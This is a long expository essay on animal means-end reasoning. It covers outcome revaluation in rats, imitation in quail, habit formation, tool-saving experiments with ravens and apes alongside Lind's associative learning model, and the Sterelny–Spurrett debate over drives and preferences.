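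Papineau's and Dickinson's accounts differ over whether a rat can learn that an action produces something it doesn't want. On Papineau's account, the rat remembers that pulling the chain delivers sucrose only because getting sucrose was rewarding at the time. Without a reward, nothing would have reinforced the pulling. On Dickinson's account, the rat could learn that the chain delivers sucrose even if it had no use for sucrose.

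Suppose, then, that full rats explore a box where pulling a chain releases an unfamiliar food, which they ignore, and pressing a lever releases nothing. Later, when the rats are hungry, the experimenter lets them eat this food in another cage and returns them to the box still hungry. If they favour the chain as soon as they return, they must have stored what pulling it did even though it brought no reward, and Papineau's explanation fails. The experimenter would have to check that the full rats hadn't been working for the food during exploration, since novelty can be mildly rewarding. Tolman and Honzik's rats, which learned a maze over ten trials without food, passed a similar test, but they learned a layout rather than what an action produces.

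A positive result would not quite prove Dickinson right, because a simple association between pulling and the food, formed without reward, would be enough to produce it, and such an association needn't resemble a sentence. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because rats that are full might not notice what the chain does.

### Learning by watching

Since rats can perform strongly novel actions, Papineau looked for a different ability that they lack. The rats in the experiments had pulled the chain and drunk the sucrose themselves, so he suggested that only humans can learn that an action leads to an outcome by watching someone else perform it.

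Papineau illustrates the idea with a story about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. Their trainers sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire, where they burst open and the monkeys can get at the flesh. The monkeys apparently never learned from this to put coconuts in the fire themselves, and when one monkey did somehow learn to do it, the others didn't copy it. Papineau heard the story from the philosopher Ned Block, who heard it from Marc Hauser, and he offers it to make the logic clear, not as evidence.

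Ordinary conditioning would leave the monkeys in this position. An observer that gets a share of the coconut is rewarded, but the reward can't reinforce putting coconuts in fires, because the observer was only watching. Classical conditioning may teach it to associate a coconut in a fire with food. It will then salivate and approach when it sees one there, but that won't make it put one in. A person who saw a coconut fall from a tree into a fire and burst would know at once how to open the next one.

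Animals pick up behaviour from each other, but much of this requires no understanding of what the behaviour achieves. In the 1940s, the habit of pecking open milk bottles spread quickly among British blue tits. Novices may have followed experienced birds to the bottles and then learned by trial and error. Some animals mimic others' movements without any sign that they know what the movements are for. Papineau hypothesised that no non-human animal copies an action because it has seen the action bring something it wants.

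Experiments on Japanese quail refuted it. In 1998, Akins and Zentall let untrained quail watch a trained bird press a lever with its beak or its foot. Half of the observers saw the trained bird get food for this, and half saw it get nothing. Papineau and Heyes report that observers that had seen the food tended to use the same body part as the bird they had watched. Among the others, whether they had watched pecking or stepping made no difference to how often they pecked or stepped. Following an experienced bird to the right place can't explain this, because all the observers had seen a bird at the same lever.

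In 2001, Dorrance and Zentall found that observer quail also had to be hungry while watching to copy the action. Those that had watched on a full stomach didn't copy it, even if they were hungry when they got to the lever. If they had learned that pecking brings food, they should have been able to use that knowledge later. Incentive learning doesn't seem to explain the failure, since adult quail must often have eaten while hungry and so should already know what food is worth in that state.

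Papineau discusses three possible explanations:

- **Empathy.** A hungry quail that sees another eating feels a faint version of the same satisfaction. This reinforces its tendency to mimic what the other bird has just done. A full quail feels no such satisfaction.
- **Secondary reinforcement.** Quail feed in groups, so a hungry quail has usually seen other birds eating just before its own hunger was relieved. The sight of another bird eating has therefore become rewarding in itself, though only to a hungry bird. Cecilia Heyes suggested this explanation to him.
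- **Attention.** A full quail takes no interest in food and doesn't watch closely. Some quite different mechanism would then have to explain how a hungry one learns.

The first two explanations assume that quail already tend to mimic each other. This tendency is itself puzzling, because a quail sees something very different when it pecks a lever than when it watches another quail peck, and it is unclear how it recognizes the two movements as the same. Papineau and Heyes call this the correspondence problem and set it aside, noting that it is usual to assume an innate tendency to mimic in birds.

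Papineau leaves it to his readers to design experiments that would decide between the three explanations. One could raise quail that always feed alone. The sight of another bird eating should not have become a secondary reinforcer for them, so if they still copied rewarded actions, that would count against the second explanation. One could also measure how long full and hungry quail watch the demonstrator. If both watch for the same length of time, inattention is an unlikely explanation.

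Papineau thinks that if quail rely on a learned liking for the sight of other birds eating, a more powerful, empathetic kind of imitation might still be peculiar to humans. If quail and humans share the empathetic mechanism, many other species presumably have it too, and the distinctive feature of human minds must be something else. He offers no further hypothesis. He still conjectures that learning from observation was a crucial step in the evolution of means-end reasoning, because it freed animals from having to try each action themselves.

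### "Rational" and "associative" explanations

Papineau and Heyes use the quail to argue against dividing explanations into "rational" and merely "associative" ones. A rational explanation would be that the quail wanted food, believed that pecking would bring it, and pecked for that reason.

They first propose an experiment that seems to test one explanation against the other. Hungry quail would watch demonstrators get one food by pecking and a different-looking but equally tasty food by stepping. Before the test, the observers would eat as much as they wanted of one of these foods. If the sight of feeding had merely given them an urge to peck at the lever, the meal should make no difference. If they had formed beliefs about what each action brings, they should perform the action for the food they had just eaten less often.

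Even this second result would not show that quail reason rather than rely on associations, although it would rule out a habit. The birds might have learned to associate each action with its food. In a model that Dickinson published in 1994, activating the representation of a devalued food inhibits, through a feedback loop, the action associated with that food.

Papineau and Heyes then look for a definition of "rational" that would rescue the contrast:

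- If rational behaviour is behaviour that depends on representations, conditioned animals qualify, because their dispositions already carry information about what their actions bring.
- If rational thought is thought that follows norms of good reasoning, the definition is premature, because psychologists first need to find out how animals do think.
- If rational thought is thought without limits on what it can infer, then no animal without language is likely to have it. To explain behaviour by unlimited powers of inference is also hardly to explain it at all.

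In their view, each mechanism that evolution adds allows only some new inferences. A quail that has associated the sight of pecking with the sight of food has information about what pecking brings, but that information is stored where it cannot guide the quail's own pecking. The useful question is which extra mechanism, if any, makes it available.

Savanah keeps the old contrast between association and rationality. He defines rationality as conscious inference with concepts, and won't credit rats with it while a plausible associative explanation is available. If psychologists can always make an associative model richer, as Dickinson's model suggests, rats may never meet that standard, however flexibly they behave.

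Papineau and Heyes are right that the labels "rational" and "associative" explain little, but it still matters for means-end reasoning whether an animal can combine what it knows about an action with a goal that the action has never served. An entirely associative mechanism could let it do so. Revaluation tests show that rats can do this in a simple box with two actions and two foods, but not how far they could extend it to other actions and goals.

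### How practice makes habits

Whether a rat passes a revaluation test also depends on how much training it has had. *Investigating habits* describes early work by Adams, in which rats learned to press a lever for a reward and then became averse to the reward. Rats that had not trained far beyond mastering the task pressed less. After much longer training, rats in many experiments have kept working for a reward they no longer want. The usual interpretation is that the action begins as goal-directed and becomes a habit.

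Psychologists have found it hard to reproduce this change in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five experiments, conducted between 2011 and 2016, that were meant to strengthen habits through repetition. Two had people press keys to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task designed to detect slips of action, and two repeated a well-known 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues with food rewards. Longer training did not induce habits in any of the five.

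Even apparent successes are open to doubt. In the Tricomi task, people eat one of the foods until they are full, and the experimenter then checks whether they still press a key to earn it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) points out that participants know nobody will make them eat what they earn. They may keep pressing because they want the food for later, think the point of the experiment is to get a high score, are bored, or were never really full. Their pressing would then look like habit even though they had good reasons for it.

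The early stage of the pattern is well supported in rodents. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training could drink a flavoured milkshake for 45 minutes before each test. They pressed the lever less if the milkshake was the flavour they had worked for than if it was a different one. The later stage depends on details of the experiment in ways that theories of habit don't obviously predict. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) found that rats working for sucrose became insensitive to devaluation, while rats working for grain pellets did not, although the two groups had pressed at similar rates in training. Each group had only five rats, so the contrast needs repeating.

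Researchers also sometimes infer a habit from a missing effect. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (2026), 20 ordinary mice did not press significantly less after devaluation (p = 0.17), whereas 15 mice of a strain used to study autism did (p = 0.032). The paper concludes that only the ordinary mice had formed a habit. But a test on 20 mice can easily miss a modest drop. Directly comparing the size of the drop in the two strains would be better evidence than finding a significant drop in only one of them.

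Rats seem less prone to form habits when they can choose between actions. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) trained rats on schedules in which a press produced a reward only after an interval, averaging 15 seconds in one part of the session and 90 seconds in another. Earlier work had suggested that habits form faster when rewards are scarce, but these rats, which had several actions and outcomes available, remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

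The paper offers another explanation. When rewards come rarely, a rat may take longer to learn which action produces which reward, so it could fail a devaluation test early in training and pass it after several hundred rewards, the reverse of the usual order. The early failure would then mean that the rat had not yet learned what its actions produce, rather than that a habit had replaced this knowledge.

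Rats and mice can form habits, but long practice doesn't guarantee that they will. Habits seem most likely to form when the animal has only one action to perform and one reward to get, so that remembering the outcome would seldom change what it did. An animal that regularly chooses between actions with different results has more reason to keep track of those results, even after long practice.

### Beyond mammals and birds

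If knowledge of outcomes were found only in mammals and birds, it would probably need an unusually complex brain. Tests on more distantly related animals are therefore valuable, but few meet the standard of the rat experiments.

Insects provide the closest parallel. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (2021) describes crickets that went without water for three days and then had four trials in which an odour came with water. When the experimenters let them drink their fill a day later, the crickets no longer preferred the odour. After more training, crickets kept responding to it even when they weren't thirsty. Honeybees also respond less to an odour that used to signal sugar once experimenters have paired the sugar with bitter quinine.

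These results look much like those with rats, but the training was classical, so the cricket did not have to learn that anything it did would produce water. Crickets can also learn about odours from other crickets. In *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets* (2020), the experimenters gave crickets that had learned in this way all the water they wanted before testing them. This resembles the experiment Papineau and Heyes proposed for quail, except that it tests a preference for an odour rather than the choice of an action.

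*Habit formation circuit in Drosophila Melanogaster* (Kjartansson, Subay and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by the same group in which fruit flies could learn both from an external signal and from the results of their own behaviour. The signal dominated at first, but when the researchers doubled the training, the flies formed habits. This fits the pattern in rats, though the researchers did not change the value of the outcome.

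There is less evidence for fish and cephalopods. Zebrafish that had learned to swim down a channel for a rich reward kept up the same speed when it was replaced by a poorer one, whereas rats in Tolman's laboratory that found sunflower seeds instead of their usual bran mash ran more slowly on the next trial. The zebrafish may have been swimming out of habit, but swapping one reward for another changes the outcome itself, which is the weakness that Adams and Dickinson set out to avoid. Cuttlefish are good at judging food, and *Cuttlefish use the negation of dead prey to judge food value* (2026) is a study of how they assess live and dead prey. To pass a revaluation test, a cuttlefish would also have to connect a food with an action it had learned for getting that food.

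A study published in June 2026 by Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues tested novel action directly in bumblebees that had learned to find sugar at a blue artificial flower. The researchers moved the flower to the ceiling of a small arena, out of reach, and left a ball on the floor. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, many of the bees moved the ball under the flower and climbed onto it. Bees also succeeded in harder versions where they couldn't see the flower while moving the ball, and so couldn't simply steer towards it.

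How novel this was depends on what the bees had done before. According to the university's account, they had learned only that the flower meant sugar and that the ball was movable and harmless. *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) adds that, depending on their group, bees could also have had experience of moving a ball to get at a reward. For those bees, moving a ball to get sugar was not strongly novel, but placing it beneath something and standing on it was still new. Ordinary conditioning doesn't readily explain how a bee could do that without seeing the flower.

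Revaluation could show whether the bees moved the ball to get the sugar. Experimenters could let trained bees find quinine at the blue flower, in a place with no ball, and then give them the ceiling problem for the first time. Bees that move the ball because they expect this to help them reach sugar should now leave it alone, while bees that move balls out of curiosity or in play should move them as much as before.

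## Ravens and apes: planning ahead or learned chains of reward

A rat in a revaluation test chooses between levers in front of it. Planning is harder because the animal has to act now to prepare for something it can only do later, often in another place. In the best-known experiments, apes and ravens save a tool for a task that isn't yet available. The experimenters concluded that the animals were planning, but a fairly simple learning model behaves in much the same way.

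### Saving a tool for later

Psychologists call these experiments spoon tests, after an Estonian folktale. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes one to bed.

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave bonobos and orangutans a test of this kind. They first taught the apes to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic tube into it. In the test, a transparent panel blocked the container, and the tube lay in the room with three useless objects. The experimenters then led the ape out, removed any objects it had left, and let it back in an hour later with the panel gone. The ape could get the grapes only if it had taken the tube and brought it back.

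According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 trials each and succeeded on seven on average, though one ape succeeded on 15 and another on two. The best ape of each species then did the test with an overnight delay and succeeded about half the time. In a third experiment, the apes needed a hook instead of a tube, and they saved the right tool even though they couldn't see the apparatus when they chose. One orangutan brought back the wrong object and reshaped it until it worked. Mulcahy found this the most impressive behaviour, but it happened only once and the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

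The apes might have carried tools simply because carrying them had led to food. As a control, Mulcahy and Call rewarded some apes for bringing the hook back, without letting them use it. These apes seldom brought it back, which suggested that the others had been saving tools in order to use them. But the apes in the control also didn't get food by using the hook, and they waited a long time between picking it up and being rewarded, so apes relying on simple learning might have done badly too.

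Eleven years later, *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) adapted the test for ravens. Earlier evidence of planning in birds came mostly from jays that hide food, and critics had argued that such birds might plan only when hoarding. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore chose two tasks that ravens don't do in the wild. The tasks were using a stone to release food from a box and trading a bottle cap to a person for food. Five hand-raised adults took part, four in each task.

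The ravens practised with the stone and the bottle cap, and had a chance to learn that certain other objects were useless. Before the first test with the stone, they saw the box with food in it but had no stone, then watched the experimenters take the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they could choose one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. The experimenters brought the box back 15 minutes after that. In some later experiments, the tray also held a small treat, which a bird could eat at once if it gave up the stone or the bottle cap. The table lists the experiments in order and shows how often the ravens chose the useful object.

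| Experiment | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15-minute wait, treat on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17-hour wait | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| No wait, treat on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The birds usually went on to use what they had chosen. After the 17-hour wait, they completed the task in 89 per cent of trials with the stone and 96 per cent with the bottle cap.

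Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize the first trial of each task, before the birds could have learned anything from the test. The ravens chose the right object in all eight of these trials, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 attempts. A habit formed during the test can't explain this result, but the birds had been rewarded during practice before the test began.

They also argue that the ravens took the delay into account. The birds chose the treat over the stone in about a quarter of trials when they had to wait to use the stone, and never when they didn't. If the stone had simply become valuable in itself, the wait should not have affected their choice. But the experiment without a wait came last, after dozens of rewarded trials, so extra practice could explain some of the difference.

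### How value passes back along a chain

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a model that can't imagine the future. It combines classical and instrumental conditioning, and gets from one to the other by secondary reinforcement. It stores two kinds of value: *v*, the value of doing behaviour B in the presence of stimulus S, and *w*, the learned value of S itself. When the animal does B and then meets a new stimulus S′, both values move a fraction *α* of the way towards the value of S′:

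Δ*v*(S→B) = *α*[*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S→B)]

Δ*w*(S) = *α*[*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

Here *u* is an inborn value, such as the value of food. The second equation allows an initially unrewarding object to become rewarding. For the raven, the chain runs from the stone to the box to the food, and value passes back along it one link at a time.

Lind set *α* at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6. This example starts all the learned values at zero and leaves out the small penalties he gave to actions. The first time the raven uses the stone, the box gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The stone gains nothing, because the box was still worth nothing when the raven brought the stone to it. On the second trial, the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 and the box rises to 2.16. After ten trials the stone is worth about 3.7, and after 35 it is worth nearly as much as the food.

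The value of picking up the stone grows at the same rate, and the simulated raven chooses higher-valued actions more often. In Lind's version, the chance of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If taking the stone is worth 3.7, taking the treat is worth 2, and taking any of three useless objects is worth 0, the raven will take the stone about 80 per cent of the time. It is choosing the most valuable object in front of it, even though it seems to be resisting temptation for the sake of a later reward.

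This result depends on secondary reinforcement. When Lind ran the model without *w*, only an immediate reward could strengthen an action. Those simulated birds never learned to take the stone, because food never came straight after taking it, and they chose the treat more and more often.

### How well the model fits

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure, using the same learning rate and other settings throughout. The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance, and the ravens did better than the apes, as in the real studies. The ravens had more practice and a chance to learn which objects were useless. The simulated ravens also did worse when the treat first appeared and became almost perfect in the last experiment.

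The model fits the details less well. Real ravens did better with the stone than simulated ones, perhaps because they had grown up handling many objects around people. With the bottle cap, the simulated ravens almost never took the treat, while the real ravens took it in 15 of the 56 trials that included a wait. In Mulcahy and Call's control, the simulated apes brought back the tool more often than the real apes did. Lind concludes only that associative learning could account for both studies, not that the animals learned this way.

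A more serious limitation is that the model would fail an outcome revaluation test, which rats often pass, because making the food unattractive would not change the stored value of the stone. Lind acknowledges that he left out changes in motivation and suggests adding them, but to pass the test, a model would also need to store which outcome each action brings.

Revaluation could therefore help to show whether ravens plan or follow learned chains of reward. Experimenters could train birds to get one food with a stone and another with a bottle cap, then make one of the foods unattractive and offer both objects for use the next day. In Lind's model, the birds would choose as before, while birds that expected a particular food should switch at once to the object that gets them the other food. The experimenters should pair the food with illness rather than let the birds eat their fill, because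 a bird that could plan might expect to be hungry again by morning. As with the quail, a switch wouldn't prove that the birds were reasoning, but Lind's model couldn't explain it.

### Crows with more than one useful tool

In a 2018 reply to earlier critics of the raven study, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in an area where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition. The definition covers what the animal achieves but not how, so we can't use it to determine whether ravens reason.

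Tests with several useful tools are a better reply. In the training that Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) describe in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, crows saw an apparatus containing food, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The test was whether they picked the right tool for the apparatus they had seen. One fixed value per tool isn't enough, because the best tool depends on the apparatus. A crow might still have learned which tool to choose after seeing each apparatus. To reproduce this, Lind's model would need a memory of what the bird saw five minutes earlier and values that depended on that memory.

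Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave crows problems that required using one tool to get another. The crows could not see one stage from another, so they had to remember what was where. A crow could still have carried a tool around and worked out what to do when it saw the next stage, so the researchers looked separately at trials in which the crow took the tool straight to one apparatus. Two crows tested in 2017 chose correctly on 12 of 14 and 14 of 18 such trials, and two tested in 2018 solved the problem on 20 of 20 and 16 of 20 trials.

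Vonk (2019) replied that an associative explanation was still possible, so it was unclear whether the crows had represented future states. The crows had learned about parts of the problem in training, some of which may have become rewarding in themselves. But they also had to remember which tool was where, and it would take a specific model to show that learned values and simple memory were enough to explain the crows' behavior.

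Evidence against purely associative accounts isn't necessarily evidence of planning. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) argues that birds have other cognitive mechanisms, and gives the example of chicks that, without any previous experience, can go round a barrier to reach something, even though they must first move away from it. This is a good reason to doubt that all intelligent behaviour is learned by association, but natural selection could have given chicks a special routine for getting round barriers.

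### The cost of searching

Lind and his colleagues Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda have a more general reason to doubt that many animals plan. They argue that mental search takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible plans grows so quickly with each added step. An animal that looks five steps ahead, with ten possible actions at each step, has 100,000 sequences to consider. Even at a hundred a second, it would need almost 17 minutes to assess them all.

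The animal's knowledge also has to be accurate. An animal that correctly predicts the result of each action 90 per cent of the time will be right about an entire five-step plan only 59 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent. With 70 per cent accuracy per action, that falls to 17 per cent. Planning is therefore useful only if the animal has accurate knowledge and enough time to use it.

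Learning a chain from the end avoids most of this search. An animal that has learned to get food from a box needs only to learn how to reach the box, then how to reach the step before that. With ten options at each of five steps, it would need at most 50 tries if it could recognise the right action the first time it performed it. Trainers make this possible by teaching the last step first. An animal on its own may have to stumble on a complete sequence before the earlier steps can gain any value from the reward.

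Planners can also take shortcuts, so the figure of 100,000 applies only to an exhaustive search. If an animal's knowledge rules out all but two actions at each step, only 32 five-step sequences remain, and working backwards from the goal can reduce the search further. An animal that doesn't search in its head may have to search by acting, which takes longer and can get it killed.

Spoon tests require hardly any search. The raven picks one of four or five objects and later uses it in a way it has already practised, so the difficulty of searching is a weak argument against planning in that experiment. It is a stronger reason to doubt that success there shows ravens can work out long plans in unfamiliar situations. Planning could be widespread among animals when it takes only a few steps or when they know their surroundings well, and still be rare otherwise.

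### Camp and Shupe's criteria

Camp and Shupe's account of instrumental reasoning in animals rules out learned chains even when they produce the right behaviour. In their view, an animal reasons about means when it brings about an intermediate state because it represents that state as something that could make a difference to reaching its goal. The animal must meet three further conditions:

- It doesn't want the intermediate state for its own sake.
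- It represents the causal connection as holding in the world, not just as a result of its own past or possible actions.
- It is sensitive to the quality of its information, and would change its behaviour if it learned that the connection had changed.

None of this requires language, because the animal could use something like a diagram of causes or imagine how events would unfold. The animal also doesn't need to know a general causal law. Camp and Shupe think it is enough to grasp that this particular action would make the difference. This is less than Papineau requires, because an animal could grasp the one connection that solves a problem and still have no knowledge that it could use for other goals.

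A stone has no natural value to a raven, but a raven that keeps one overnight to open a box may have come to value it because it repeatedly led to food. Kabadayi and Osvath's main evidence against this is the effect of the delay, which practice might partly explain.

The raven had also learned what the stone does by using it. To test whether ravens understand more than that, experimenters could let one that had never used the box watch a stone slide off a ledge into the box and release food. If the bird later saved a stone for the box, it would have worked out what to do from an event it had only watched.

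The remaining condition would be easy to test. After a raven had learned the task, the experimenters could show it that the box was jammed. A bird that was reasoning should stop saving stones for the box, while a bird that learned as Lind's model describes would keep saving them until stones had repeatedly failed to bring food. The published experiment doesn't establish that ravens meet any of the three conditions, though they may meet them all.

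Camp and Shupe are more optimistic about animals in general, and think there is substantial but not conclusive evidence of instrumental reasoning in rodents, corvids and primates. They cite a 2006 experiment in which rats seemed to distinguish a chain of causes from two effects of a common cause after only observing the events, and then acted accordingly. This bears more directly on means-end reasoning than an animal saving a tool it has already practised using.

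### Where these abilities appear

The last common ancestor of ravens and apes lived about 320 million years ago. Kabadayi and Osvath think it unlikely that this animal could plan, so if both groups can plan, the ability must have evolved at least twice. Mulcahy and Call trace the beginnings of planning in apes to an ancestor that lived more than 14 million years ago. If learned chains explain the results, neither conclusion follows. Species could then differ in curiosity, attention and range of behaviour but learn in the same way.

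Godfrey-Smith puts these abilities in a wider evolutionary context. For invertebrates, he relies on a 2013 review by Perry, Barron and Cheng that lists the kinds of learning researchers had found in each group.

| Ability | Where there is evidence for it | Likely history |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Most groups of animals with a left and right side, including a worm with 302 neurons; also a sea anemone | One very early origin, or several |
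| Instrumental conditioning | Vertebrates, bees, crabs, crickets and some molluscs | Probably several origins |
| Mental maps | Rats and honeybees, perhaps octopuses | Scattered across distant groups |
| Imitation | Tortoises and stingrays, perhaps octopuses | Almost certainly several origins |
| Testing actions in the head | Humans, possibly some other mammals and birds | Unclear |

Every animal in the review that could learn from the consequences of its actions could also learn by classical conditioning, but some animals, such as spiders and wasps, showed only classical conditioning. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks that classical conditioning probably evolved first. He is cautious about concluding that an animal lacks an ability, since a failed experiment may have used the wrong stimuli and researchers find negative results harder to publish.

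He sees no single sequence of development after instrumental conditioning. Mapping, imitation, abstraction and causal reasoning may have developed independently, and animals could have come to test actions in their heads by more than one route. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two shapes and apply the rule to new sizes, but there is no evidence that they have a rich notion of cause.

In New Caledonian crows, too, the ability to choose a tool for later use evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to turn an observed cause into an action. An animal with the second ability might see the wind shake fruit from a branch and realise that it could shake the branch itself. In 2014, Taylor and colleagues gave crows a puzzle box that posed a similar problem. Two-year-old children worked out the new action from what they had seen, but the crows didn't, although they could learn actions that brought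 them a reward.

Later papers report mixed results in other species. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) describes how scrub jays stored food where they had learned to expect no breakfast, while Canada jays failed to do so. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that squirrel monkeys have passed a test of planning for a future need that differs from a present one, but that rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed it. Parrots can wait for a better reward, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022) found no attempts to test them on more sophisticated planning. The bumblebees that moved a ball under an out-of-reach flower in 2026 are now also candidates for the ability to test actions mentally.

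Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that comparisons like these measure the same ability in each species. Birds that migrate and mammals that wean one litter before the next also prepare for the future, but psychologists don't agree on what would show that an animal represents it. Barton and Barrett think this is because psychologists take human abilities as their model and treat differences in animals' senses and movements as a nuisance to control for. They would rather study those differences as part of how each species' cognition evolved.

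The ravens provide some support for this view. In the first trials, they hid their stones and bottle caps, as ravens do with food. Kabadayi and Osvath had chosen tasks unrelated to hoarding, but the birds' success may have depended partly on their skill at hoarding. Another species might foresee the task just as well but fail because it had no good way of keeping the stone. To compare foresight fairly, experimenters would have to let each species save the tool in a way that comes naturally to it.

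## Sterelny and Spurrett: whether selection favours preferences over drives

Means-end reasoning needs a goal as well as knowledge. The raven experiments tested what the birds knew about stones and bottle caps, and assumed that they wanted food. In *Thought in a Hostile World*, Kim Sterelny asked why any animal should have evolved states that represent its goals, when drives such as hunger and thirst already lead it to eat and drink. He concluded that drives serve most animals well enough. The philosopher David Spurrett thinks that an animal with one body and several things to do with it can often benefit from ranking its options by value.

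Sterelny and Spurrett use the word "preference" differently. Sterelny means an inner state much like an explicit representation of a goal in the outside world. Spurrett means a value attached to an action or outcome, which guides choice whether or not the animal represents a goal. This difference accounts for only part of their disagreement.

### Why belief doesn't explain preference

In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett (2015) sets out Sterelny's argument in detail. It begins with animals that respond to a single cue, such as a cockroach that runs when it feels a puff of air. One cue is enough if it reliably signals what matters to the animal, but often it doesn't, and other animals take advantage. Some predators attract fireflies by copying the flashes that fireflies use to find mates. A reed warbler that may have a cuckoo's egg in its nest takes account of the egg's size, colour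 and shape, when it appeared, and whether there has been a cuckoo nearby. Sterelny thinks that belief-like states evolved where animals had to combine cues in this way and could put the result to several uses.

Sterelny argues that there is much less pressure of this kind inside the body. The parts of an animal share its fate, so they gain nothing by deceiving one another, and selection should make their signals clear and reliable. If thirst makes an animal drink whenever it is short of water, it is hard to see what the animal would gain from preferences about drinks instead. When two drives conflict, a built-in order of priority can determine which one the animal acts on.

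Beliefs and preferences are therefore not a "package deal", as Sterelny (2001) puts it in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*. An animal could represent its surroundings in some detail and still be moved by a simple hierarchy of drives. But he thinks that preferences could not have evolved without belief-like states. He calls his own answers about the function of preferences speculative, and wouldn't bet on them.

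Sterelny expects selection to favour preferences over drives when an animal has many possible responses to the same situation, or when its needs change or include some that its ancestors never had. He also thinks some goals are too varied for a drive to detect. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post about his book, gives his example of social status among primates. The situations that raise a primate's status have no sight or sound in common, so the animal has to track social relationships instead. Hominids are the only animals Sterelny is confident have preferences in his sense, and he doubts that even humans have fully changed from drives to preferences.

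### Four marks of a preference

According to Sterelny, preferences differ from drives in four ways. They free motivation from immediate felt reward, they can aim at changes in the outside world, animals can learn new ones, and animals can rank them. Papineau replied to each point in his 2004 discussion of the book and concluded that the difference is only one of degree.

On felt reward, Sterelny thinks that quenching thirst brings an immediate pleasant sensation, while a desire to read *Middlemarch* again doesn't require one. Papineau responds by citing Elliott, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Elliott had lost the ability to react emotionally to real or imagined events, and he could ponder an everyday choice for half an hour without deciding. Papineau says you wouldn't be moved to read the novel if the thought of it didn't make you feel good. The case is good evidence that human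 preferences depend on feeling, but the feeling can come from an imagined outcome, whereas a thirsty animal needn't imagine anything. Sterelny's distinction still holds if he means that preferences don't require a present sensation, rather than that they require no feeling at all.

Sterelny also says that a preference can aim at something external, such as a new roof, while a drive registers an internal quantity, such as blood sugar. Papineau's counterexample is the male sex drive. Hormones may turn it on and off, but its function is to impregnate a female, which is a change in the outside world. This refutes the distinction as Sterelny draws it. But a drive can have the function of bringing about an outcome without containing a separate state that represents it, as in Papineau's example of the apple-shaking primate. The more useful distinction is between only having a target and having an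 inner state that represents the target and can change independently.

Papineau's strongest reply is that many birds and mammals acquire new wants through secondary reinforcement, so an animal can come to want anything it can recognise. Humans may want more things than seagulls do simply because they can represent more things. Secondary reinforcement could also explain much of the social status example. A primate that could recognise a rise in status, and found that good things followed, could learn to want higher status without any new kind of motivation.

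The remaining mark of preferences is that they are ranked. Sterelny describes drives as a winner-take-all system in which the strongest controls behaviour and the rest have no effect. He contrasts this with chimpanzees that suppress their cries while mating, apparently because they want to avoid detection as well as to mate. Papineau sees no reason why simpler animals shouldn't do the same sort of thing. An animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time doesn't need to choose between hunger and fear. If hunger and fear prompt incompatible actions, only one can control what the animal does, whether it has drives or preferences.

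Papineau is right that combined behaviour proves little, and *Drives and Preferences* also suggests that Sterelny may have merely stipulated that drives are winner-take-all. But Papineau overlooks compromise. Suppose a hungry animal can feed at a rich but dangerous site, feed at a poor but safe one, or stay hidden. Hunger alone would send it to the rich site, and fear alone would keep it hidden. The poor site may be the best choice overall, even though neither drive alone would lead the animal there. To choose it for that reason, the animal has to weigh food against danger.

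### One body and several uses for it

Spurrett makes this kind of weighing central to his account. He first questions whether internal signals are as clear as Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar, even though nobody intends to deceive. The body also has no single thermometer. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. An animal has to combine many uneven signals to register how cold it is, much as the reed warbler combines cues about an egg.

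His more important point is that an animal with perfect information about a need still wouldn't know what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated one can drink or eat, since almost all food contains some water. These options differ in how much energy and time they take and how dangerous they are. In *Important Sources*, his notes on Sterelny's book, Spurrett (2013) had already expressed surprise at how little Sterelny says there about choosing between mutually exclusive actions.

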